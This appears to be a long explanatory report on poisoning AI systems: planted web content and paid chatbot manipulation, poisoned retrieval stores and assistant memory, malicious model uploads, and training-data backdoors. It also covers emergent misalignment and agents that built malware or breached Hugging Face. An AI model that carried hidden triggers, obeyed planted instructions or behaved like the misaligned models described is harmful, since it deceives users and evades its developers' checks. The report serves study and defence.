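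Alber and colleagues also tried to repair poisoned models. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplied relevant abstracts from a collection of 23 million, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these methods significantly reduced the harmful output. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two methods had little chance of working. The researchers acknowledge that results might differ for a finished assistant.

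### Checking answers against a map of medical facts

The researchers had more success with a check on the model's output. It relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as two medical concepts and the relationship between them, such as "aspirin – may treat – headache". Theirs contained 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts. GPT-4 breaks a passage into statements of this form. A second program then matches each statement to the closest concepts and relationship in the graph, to allow for differences in wording such as "lung cancer" and "lung carcinoma". If the graph does not contain the resulting fact, the check flags the passage as potentially harmful.

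The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, a measure known as recall. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% were really harmful, which is its precision. The headline score of 85.7% combines the two:

$$
F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.803 \times 0.919}{0.803 + 0.919} \approx 0.857
$$

Overall accuracy, the share of all passages that the check judged correctly, was lower, at 78.1%. Together these figures reveal how often it raised false alarms. Let $h$ be the share of test passages that were harmful. The check missed $0.081h$ of all passages, and its precision implies false alarms on another $0.225h$. These errors must add up to the 21.9% that it got wrong:

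$$
0.081h + 0.225h = 0.219 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \approx 0.71
$$

About 71% of the test passages were therefore harmful and 29% harmless. False alarms made up 16% of all passages, so the check wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

That would be a serious problem in everyday use, where harmful answers should be far less common. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 answers are harmful. The check would flag about 46 of them, along with roughly 535 of the 950 harmless answers, so only 8% of its warnings would be correct. It probably flags so many harmless answers because it treats true statements missing from the graph as false. It could still be useful for choosing which answers a doctor should review, but not for blocking answers automatically.

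### Paying for a recommendation

Advertisers plant false documents to get chatbots to recommend their products. On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, covered companies that sell influence over chatbots in its annual consumer-rights programme. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an industry insider invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". He used software bought openly on a Chinese shopping site to write reviews by fictional customers and experts. A popular chatbot soon recommended the wristband, and three days later several did. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that the demonstration used just over ten fake articles.

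The sellers call their service generative engine optimisation, or GEO, after the search engine optimisation that websites use to rise in Google's results. Much of it is harmless, such as writing a clear product page. In the abusive form described by CGTN (2026), software writes large numbers of misleading articles and posts them through many accounts. An AI system then finds the same claim in several places and treats the repetition as confirmation. Li Chaozhuo, a cybersecurity professor cited by Caixin Global, points out that a model cannot reliably tell staged agreement from a real consensus.

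A three-month subscription costs between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could guarantee a top-three recommendation on any AI platform, but this was a sales pitch rather than a measurement. The Apollo-9 was also an easy case because of the data void around it. Getting a chatbot to prefer a poor wristband to well-known brands would be harder.

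*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) uses the label that Chinese regulators and media have given to the practice. The practice is mostly poisoned retrieval, since three days is too short for training. The label also has a political use in China. China Media Project notes that officials group "AI poisoning" with "value infiltration" and attacks by hostile forces, and argues that a real consumer problem helps justify wider control over what AI systems tell people.

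In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes putting a made-up article on his own little-visited website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating it as fact. A second article, about invented traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, had the same result.

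Germain found companies doing this in earnest. Reviews of one medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online. He also cites research in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. CUHK Business School describes a less visible method, in which a brand posts a question on Reddit or Quora and then recommends its own product from a second account. Forum posts can also mislead chatbots when nobody intends them to. Google's AI summaries once recommended putting glue on pizza, based on an old Reddit joke.

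### Poisoned document stores

Companies also build chatbots that answer from their own collection of documents, such as product manuals or hospital guidelines. An attacker who can add a file to the collection doesn't have to compete with the whole web. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the first study of this attack. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved documents. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, and writes texts that must do two things:

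$$
P(\text{false answer}) = P(\text{text is retrieved}) \times P(\text{model uses it} \mid \text{text is retrieved})
$$

The attack succeeded 90% of the time with five planted texts for each question in a database of millions of texts. The size of the database gave little protection because the model never reads most of it. If a system retrieves the five best matches and all five are forgeries, the model has no true document to compare them with. The defences the researchers tested were insufficient.

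A year later, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricted the attacker to one text per question and reported better results than earlier attacks. This is more worrying, because a single forgery will usually appear alongside genuine documents, and the attack succeeds only if the model relies on the forgery instead. Defenders have tried examining the model as well as the documents. *RevPRAG* (2024) analyses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while answering, for signs that the answer came from a poisoned text.

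These experiments assume that the attacker can add documents and knows roughly what users will ask. That is realistic for a system that searches public web pages or customer uploads, but much less so for one that searches a hospital's guidelines, which only a few employees can edit.

### Instructions left in an assistant's memory

Some companies target the notes that an assistant keeps about its user. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, along with the request for a summary. If the assistant saves that as a preference, it may favour the company weeks later in a conversation about something else.

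Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. One of the businesses sold security products. Ready-made code for such buttons is freely available, so a company doesn't need technical skill to add one.

Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The harms the company describes, such as a business owner losing the firm's reserves after biased advice about cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

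This attack is prompt injection with a lasting effect and does not alter the model's training. It reaches only people who click the button, whereas a planted web page can affect anyone who asks a relevant question. It is the easiest to undo because most assistants let users view and delete what the assistant has saved, though few people would think to check.

### Who gets hurt, and what limits the damage

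Patients face the greatest risk from forged medical papers. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, more than 40 million people use ChatGPT for health information. The article also quotes a researcher who found that models make more errors when false text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it. A forged paper is therefore more dangerous than a forum post with the same claim. Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients to keep the threat from bixonimania mild, but a forged paper about a drug dose could kill someone.

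A chatbot can repeat a company's ranking of itself without making clear who wrote it, and Germain notes that people rarely click the links. As a result, buyers may pay for a worse product. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that users in the Chinese cases were seeing advertisements without knowing it.

Investors are also a target. An executive in the GEO business told Caixin Global that listed companies meet with vendors before announcing their earnings to plan the answers investors will get from chatbots. The vendors charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter and promise that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see the company's preferred version. They also offer to plant damaging information about competitors. No independent test supports the promised percentages, but the offer to attack competitors suggests that there is demand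 for it.

A firm targeted by such an attack has few good options. It can ask a website to remove a page the chatbot cites, but if the claim came from training, there may be no page left to remove. The law is also unsettled. Zhao Binghao, a law professor cited by Caixin Global, notes that China's advertising and competition laws do not clearly cover AI-generated answers. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, but Germain suggests that it may not protect them when their own chatbot makes the false statement.

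The best protection against a forgery is true sources on the same subject. Germain expects chatbots to be reliable on questions such as Plato's main ideas, because so many sources agree, and much less reliable on product recommendations, breaking news or local businesses. A firm with many independent reviews is therefore harder to defame than a new one.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published her own article about a later hot-dog contest that she had won, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because several other pages mentioned his contest, including his BBC article explaining that it was a hoax. Repeating a false claim to debunk it can evidently give it more weight in search results, at least for a while.

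Heavy publicity seems to correct a planted falsehood eventually. Chatbots now describe the Apollo-9 as the fake product from the CCTV programme, because news reports about the hoax far outnumber the original articles. But the correction applied only to that product. The day after the broadcast, a Chinese video creator used the same method to promote another invented product, and the chatbots recommended it.

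## Fake and tampered files on model-sharing sites

A poisoned web page has to get past crawlers and filters before it can affect a model, but an attacker who uploads a finished model or dataset to a sharing site only has to get a developer to download it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders that hold a model's files) on Hugging Face, the largest such site, on 26 November 2026.

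Developers use these sites because training a model from scratch takes money, time and expertise (Ali and Case, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, 2026). A small firm can download a model somebody else trained, fine-tune it on its own documents and build a product on it. Many developers also download the datasets they use for fine-tuning.

A fake or tampered file can cause harm in two ways. Its contents may be bad, for example if a dataset includes poisoned examples or a model's weights produce false answers. Or the file may run code on the developer's computer when opened, which can cause harm regardless of how the model would have answered.

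### PoisonGPT

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security used *PoisonGPT* to show how a tampered model could spread false information. They altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h" in EleutherAI.

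They used a published editing method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. ROME treats one layer of the network as a lookup table, in which a pattern of numbers representing a subject (the key) retrieves a pattern representing a fact about it. The edit adds a small correction to the layer's weights, $W$:

$$
W' = W + u v^{\top}
$$

The method chooses the lists of numbers $u$ and $v$ so that the key for the first man on the moon now retrieves Gagarin and the correction stays close to zero for other keys.

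Huynh and Hardouin made PoisonGPT by editing a model's weights directly, without planting any training data, so it is not data poisoning in the strict sense. OWASP still lists it as reading for its entry on data and model poisoning.

On the ToxiGen benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. They are probably right, but this result is poor support because ToxiGen covers hateful language, not space history.

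The upload was a demonstration, so it counts as laboratory evidence (grade A). According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but did not reveal that the model had been tampered with. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security publicly admitted what it had done.

Only EleutherAI's own administrators can upload under its real name, so the trick relied on users not noticing the missing letter. Checking where a model's weights came from is much harder than checking the name. Even a developer with the original data and code could not reproduce the weights exactly, because hardware and software introduce small random differences, and repeating the training would often cost too much. Signed records of a model's origin, covered in a later section, are meant to make this check possible.

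### Why opening a file can run code

Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects, and many model files use it. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and one type of instruction makes Python call a function. A normal model file uses this to reassemble the model's weights, but an attacker can use it to run commands on the computer that loads the file. Python follows the instructions as it reads the file, so the attacker's code can run before the model has finished loading.

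Formats that store only numbers avoid this problem. A file in the safetensors format has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading software copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. It also rejects a file if the listed blocks don't fill it exactly, so a program can't be hidden at the end.

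A repository can be unsafe even if its weights file is safe. Some models come with their own Python code, and Hugging Face's Transformers library has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that allows this code to run. Switching the setting off should protect developers, but in June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a way around it. *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model load* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that an attacker could run code through a model's configuration file. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x (Tarre, 2026, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*).

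### Malicious uploads found so far

In 2024, the security company JFrog flagged about 100 models on Hugging Face as worrying. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that around 20% of them opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the victim's computer. JFrog acknowledged that other security researchers may have uploaded some of the models. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickle files more safely, cites another discovery of malicious models on the site, made by the firm ReversingLabs. Rapid7 found pickle files there that installed remote access trojans, programs that give an attacker lasting control of a computer.

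Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600 for that site. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Many files that researchers call malicious seem to be harmless tests. In a standard collection of 84 such files, 16 only printed text.

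In one of the two real cases, the file was disguised as a version of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The real model's weights would take up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained only a command to open a reverse shell. The other file collected information about the computer and its user accounts and sent it to outside servers.

In May 2026, attackers copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a tool for finding and removing personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake page added instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that took screenshots and stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack needed no pickle file because users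 ran the script themselves.

Another campaign began in September 2026. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (2026), a Russian report on research by Pluto Security, describes 31 repositories disguised as small test versions of Qwen2. The attackers targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics chips. If a user allowed the model's code to run, the code secretly mined cryptocurrency, and some versions also opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face removed the first accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

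Düzgün's scan in November 2026 found five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. The attackers exploited the chat template, a small script in the file that formats each conversation for the model. In three of the models, the template could insert a hidden instruction telling an agent to download and run a program. The other two had a Windows trojan stored after the weights, in a part of the file that loading software doesn't read. The trojan couldn't run by itself, so the attacker later changed the template to make the model show users a command that would unpack it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) notes that people who downloaded these two models before the change have the trojan but not the template that activates it.

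All five models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning without the usual safety limits. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July, so using the label as bait did not make these five stand out.

| Upload in 2026 | What it did | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model, March | Opened a reverse shell | 108 in three days |
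| Fake Privacy Filter, May | Stole passwords and wallets | About 244,000 in under 18 hours, almost certainly inflated |
| 31 fake Qwen2 models, from September | Mined cryptocurrency; some opened a reverse shell | Over 32,000, of which 28,412 for one model |
| Five "uncensored" GGUF models, November | Carried a trojan or gave agents hidden instructions | 2,428 |

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people an attack harmed. The fake Privacy Filter became the site's top trending repository, but 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had usernames that matched two auto-generated patterns. Even a genuine download doesn't infect a computer unless someone runs the file.

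The attacker's earnings are better evidence that the mining campaign had real victims. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. Its researchers also saw nine machines, probably belonging to one organisation, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

AI agents can now produce such uploads too. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case JFrog found in November, in which an agent published a fake Llama model that stole login details. The code ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's password and access key. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

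Criminals also use the site to advertise ordinary malware, as with the 3,501 pages for fake game cheats described in The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (2026).

### Who is harmed, and when

Suppose a school hires a developer to build a history chatbot. If the developer downloads a malicious pickle file, the attacker can take over the developer's computer as soon as the file loads, and the students may never see the chatbot. If the developer downloads PoisonGPT instead, the computer is unharmed and the chatbot works, but the students learn the wrong name from it months later.

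Malicious downloads and false facts also need different remedies. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the fake Privacy Filter on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password stored on it. This is a lot of work, but the developer knows what to do. To remove a false fact, somebody first has to notice it, then replace the model in every product built on it. Deleting the original download does not correct copies that other people have already fine-tuned and shared.

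Bad weights alone can also do less than malware. Matsuoka points out that even a backdoored model cannot send data to anyone if it runs on a computer with no network connection. A later section covers backdoors that leak data or run commands when an agent gives the model the means to do so.

An attacker who uses malware to steal the login of someone who publishes models or datasets could poison files in that person's genuine repository, where no misspelled name would warn users. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, they used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, then stole login details for its cloud systems. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had changed public models or datasets, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal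 breach* (2026) also reports.

Nearly all the confirmed attacks on sharing sites have involved malicious code, and none of the cases above involved editing a model's weights to spread a falsehood. One likely reason is that stolen passwords and mined cryptocurrency pay quickly. But researchers have good tools for finding malicious code and hardly any for finding a false fact in a model, so they could have missed cases like PoisonGPT.

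### What the scanners catch and miss

In September 2025, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* described Hugging Face as the only major sharing site with built-in scanners. Most scanners search a file for functions on a list of dangerous ones, without loading it as a model. This catches simple attacks, but an attacker can use an unlisted function that does the same thing, or compress the file in a way the scanner can't read.

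Ali and Case ran four such scanners on their 41 malicious models. ModelScan caught 29%, PickleScan (which Hugging Face uses) 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. Three days after the fake Qwen2 model with the reverse shell went online, Hugging Face's scanners had either found no issue or not yet checked it, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's scanners also failed to flag the most popular model in the mining campaign, whose harmful code was ordinary Python.

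False alarms are the other weakness. Across 10,000 models, the four scanners together flagged 565, and only eight of those turned out to be malicious:

$$
\text{precision} = \frac{8}{565} \approx 1.4\%
$$

A developer who gets about 70 false warnings for every real one will probably start to ignore them.

Ali and Case built a different kind of scanner, ModelShield, which runs each model in isolation and watches what it does to the computer. It raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models, but it caught only five of the eight malicious models in the sample of 10,000. It can miss code that waits for a certain date or needs Windows. It is also slower, with one copy checking about 4,856 models a day. At that rate, one copy would take almost two years to check all of Hugging Face's repositories, though a site could run many copies at once.

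A malicious file removed from one site may still be available on others. By 29 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five GGUF repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one model on Ollama, another sharing site, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

None of these scanners would detect PoisonGPT, because its edited weights are ordinary numbers and running the model does nothing unusual to the computer. Saving the model in safetensors would not help either, since the format does not check whether the model's outputs are true. A careful developer might still have noticed the missing "h" in the account name, "EleuterAI".

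## Poisoned data that makes a model abusive or unsafe

A malicious model file usually harms the developer who opens it. Toxic training data mostly harms the people who talk to the finished model, and sometimes people who have never used it. OWASP's scenario of toxic data getting past weak filters covers three different outcomes:

- **Open abuse:** the model insults, threatens or misleads people in ordinary conversations.
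- **Triggered abuse:** the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, then turns abusive.
- **Lost refusals:** the model helps with dangerous requests that it should turn down, either always or only when a trigger appears.

A model can become abusive without losing its refusals, or lose its refusals without becoming abusive, and experiments have produced both results. For example, a model that no longer refuses to help with a crime can still be polite.

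### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with a teenager's persona, on Twitter. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Some users set out to make Tay post offensive messages, and it was soon posting Nazi slogans and insults. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

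Microsoft had expected some abuse. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) quotes an apology by Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, who wrote that the company had built filtering into its chatbot Tay, run user studies and stress-tested it. He blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, he admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

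PCWorld points out that Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it both echoed and learned what they said. This would count as poisoning only if Tay stored the phrases and used them with other people, because mere echoing would have changed nothing in the system. Some of its replies don't seem to have come from users. Tay gave almost identical answers condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, which led the website Gizmodo to conclude that this opinion was hard-wired.

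OWASP's reading list includes a case study called "Tay Poisoning", so security bodies treat the episode as poisoning. The abusive tweets are confirmed, but poisoning is only a plausible explanation for them.

### Toxic examples without a trigger

Researchers have since run controlled versions of what users may have done to Tay. *Optimus* (2025) describes one such test on BlenderBot, Meta's chatbot. The researchers mixed a chosen percentage of toxic replies into its fine-tuning conversations, then used a classifier to measure how often its answers were toxic. They tested it with both friendly and hostile opening messages, because a chatbot that only returns insults is less harmful than one that starts them.

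In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, adding a small proportion of unsafe examples to harmless training data made three small models less safe on all three tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 32% to 41% on one test, from 62% to 86% on another, and from 56% to 60% on the third.

The starting figures are high, so the models were already poorly protected before the unsafe examples made them worse. We can't tell from these results how much the same examples would affect a commercial chatbot with extensive safety training.

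### Refusals and pretraining poison

Models learn to refuse dangerous requests mainly in post-training. An attacker who can poison only the pretraining text therefore has to teach the model an exception to a rule it hasn't learned yet. Zhang and colleagues tried this in the same study in which they planted beliefs about printers and mountains. They wrote conversations in which a user made a harmful request followed by a trigger, and the assistant complied. These conversations made up 0.1% of the pretraining text.

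The attack failed at every model size. After supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, the researchers gave the models a standard set of harmful requests with the trigger attached. They scored the responses with a safety classifier and found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones. These results contradict some later papers that list this attack among those that survive post-training.

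The trigger still changed the models' behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues asked a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model for a xenophobic speech, it produced rambling nonsense instead of refusing or writing the speech. They suspect that their models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, since the models had trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run.

In the same study, a backdoor that produced gibberish survived post-training and worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. It still had a clear effect when the poison rate was only 0.001%. Hu and colleagues later found that a backdoor for running commands usually survived better if the poison stated the rule in ordinary prose than if it imitated conversations. The refusal poison had imitated conversations, so a refusal backdoor written as prose might last longer, but neither study tested one. Zhang and colleagues also didn't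 test whether poisoned pretraining text could make a finished chatbot insult people.

### Instruction examples that excuse abuse

Attackers have had more success with the examples that teach a model to follow instructions. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) noted that OpenAI and several academic projects were collecting such examples from users, so an outsider could submit some. Wan and colleagues used a fictional spy's name as the trigger, to represent any name an attacker might choose.

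The poisoned data taught the model to classify abusive text as harmless if it mentioned the spy, not to write abuse itself. In the researchers' illustration, a model is asked whether a comment contains a threat. The comment says that fans of the spy's films deserve to be shot, and the model finds no threat.

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. They added 100 poisoned examples, or about 2% of the total. They tested the models on 13 tasks that were not in the training data, nine of which involved content such as hate speech and insults. A model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts that contained the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall.

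Most of that success came from mislabelled examples, which a careful reviewer could catch. But the attack still worked 55.6% of the time when all 100 examples had correct labels, and 77.6% of the time with 400. The researchers had picked texts that mentioned the spy often and were only just positive, so each example looked reasonable on its own.

If a social network used this model as a moderator, the model would remove threats against most people but leave up threats against the person with that name.

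In a second attack, the trigger made models fail at almost any task, such as translating or summarising. Their answers averaged two characters, while the correct answers averaged 28. Larger models were easier to poison into excusing abuse but somewhat harder to disable in this second attack.

Wan and colleagues also tried deleting the training examples that the model predicted worst. This removed half of the poison along with 6.3% of the dataset. Retraining on the rest lowered the 92.8% figure to 35.2% and reduced accuracy by 3%.

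*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), a paper on defences, tests triggered abuse directly. It combines four kinds of trigger with two payloads: insulting replies and a refusal to answer anything. One trigger is a style of writing, so there is no particular word to search for. The researchers made the insulting examples by rewriting normal answers in a hostile tone while keeping their content correct, so a reviewer who checked only the facts would approve them.

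Poison that removes refusals can look even more harmless. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes an attack in which the assistant's part of each poisoned example is only a word of agreement, such as "Sure", so a filter that looks for toxic text would find nothing to remove. After fine-tuning on a few of these examples, the model agrees to a harmful request that contains the trigger and then answers it. The model already had the harmful knowledge, and the poison only had to make it begin by agreeing.

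### Dishonest preference labels

Preference tuning gives an attacker a different way to poison a model, because it depends on people judging which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model to predict these judgements. The developer then trains the chatbot on a set of prompts to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

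Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest annotator in this process. The annotator writes harmful prompts, adds a trigger, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If $r$ is the score from the reward model, $p$ a prompt and $t$ the trigger, the attacker wants:

$$
r(p, x_{\text{safe}}) > r(p, x_{\text{harmful}}) \quad \text{but} \quad r(p + t, x_{\text{safe}}) < r(p + t, x_{\text{harmful}})
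$$

The chatbot should then learn to give harmful answers whenever the trigger appears, even on subjects the annotator never wrote about. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack with Llama 2 models and a public set of human judgements. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safe answer, and whether the chatbot learned the backdoor.

| Poisoned labels | Safe answer preferred, no trigger | Safe answer preferred, with trigger | Backdoor in the chatbot |
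|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 0.5% (212 conversations) | 74.5% | 42.5% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | Only with longer training or a single harmful topic |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, and stronger |

With only 212 dishonest labels, the reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one more than half the time when the trigger was present. Getting the chatbot itself to give harmful answers took about ten times as many labels, roughly 2,100. One reason is that the annotator can choose the prompts but not the answers the chatbot generates during training, so the chatbot has to produce a harmful answer on its own before the reward model can reward it.

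In one successful attack, the prompt was a question about how to plant a mayor's DNA at a crime scene. A chatbot with 13 billion parameters and 5% poisoned labels responded with an objection when the prompt lacked the trigger, but adding the trigger produced a response agreeing that this would be a good way to frame him.

Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the data may be impractical for a real attacker, and their set-up already favored the attacker. Nobody checked the labels, the same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers, and the developer reused the prompts in both stages of training. However, a developer could not catch the attack by searching for harmful prompts, because honest annotators must also write them to teach the model to refuse.

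Rando and Tramèr also found that the attack worked less well when the chatbot was trained twice on data with 3% poison than once on data with 5%, although the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. They conclude that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, the number of poisoned examples needed to remove refusals was nearly the same whatever the size of the dataset. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Rando and Tramèr repeated the same examples and never varied the amount of clean data. Reinforcement learning may also work differently from imitating examples.

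### Narrow bad examples with broad effects

Training data can make a model openly malicious even if it contains no abusive sentences. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each answer contained code with a security flaw that it didn't mention. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

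Surprisingly, the model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It recommended that AI enslave humanity, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband. Across eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

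Secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. *Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 conference paper that first described the effect, had already reported that a harmless motive prevents it. The apparent intention behind the answers therefore seems to matter more than the code. One explanation is that a model already has an internal representation of a malicious character, and that training it to deceive users about code strengthens that character in general. Later research supports this explanation. It found a "toxic persona" pattern in a model's internal activity that such training strengthens.

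Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to accept such requests did not become malicious in other conversations.

Other groups have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 40.7%. Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty while it answered lowered the rate only to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

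Even lists of numbers can have this effect. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue 14,927 number sequences, then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results. The numbers often had sinister associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers mainly to questions formatted like the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the harm varies a lot from question to question. The model's internal activity in response to a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how harmful its answer will be afterwards.

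Betley and colleagues mention data poisoning as a possible misuse, but the amount of bad data needed is a serious obstacle. A follow-up study mixed secure and insecure code and found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code was insecure. Slipping a few bad examples into somebody else's dataset would therefore not produce the effect. The attacker would have to supply most of the dataset, perhaps by uploading a complete one to a sharing site. A short round of further training on good examples also weakens the effect considerably, even if the examples cover a different subject.

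The results are also a limited measure of danger. Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions, used another AI model to judge the answers, and say that the test may not predict practical harm. But they also trained models that became malicious only when a trigger appeared, so a developer could ask such a model all eight questions without the trigger and see nothing wrong.

### Whether removing toxic text is the cure

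Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content, followed by separate safety training. A toxicity filter would catch some of the cruder poisoned data, but not insecure code, numbers with sinister associations or a single word of agreement. Several studies also suggest that removing every toxic page can make a model harder to correct later.

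Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer an explanation. A model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity, and it has more concepts than room for separate directions, so some of them overlap. They measure how much a concept $i$ overlaps with the others as:

$$
\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|
$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are directions of length 1. If the overlap between toxicity and medical vocabulary is 0.8, suppressing toxicity also suppresses much of the medical vocabulary. In a tiny test model, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it.

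They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. The table compares toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for models whose training data contained no 4chan posts and models whose data contained 10%.

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
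|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
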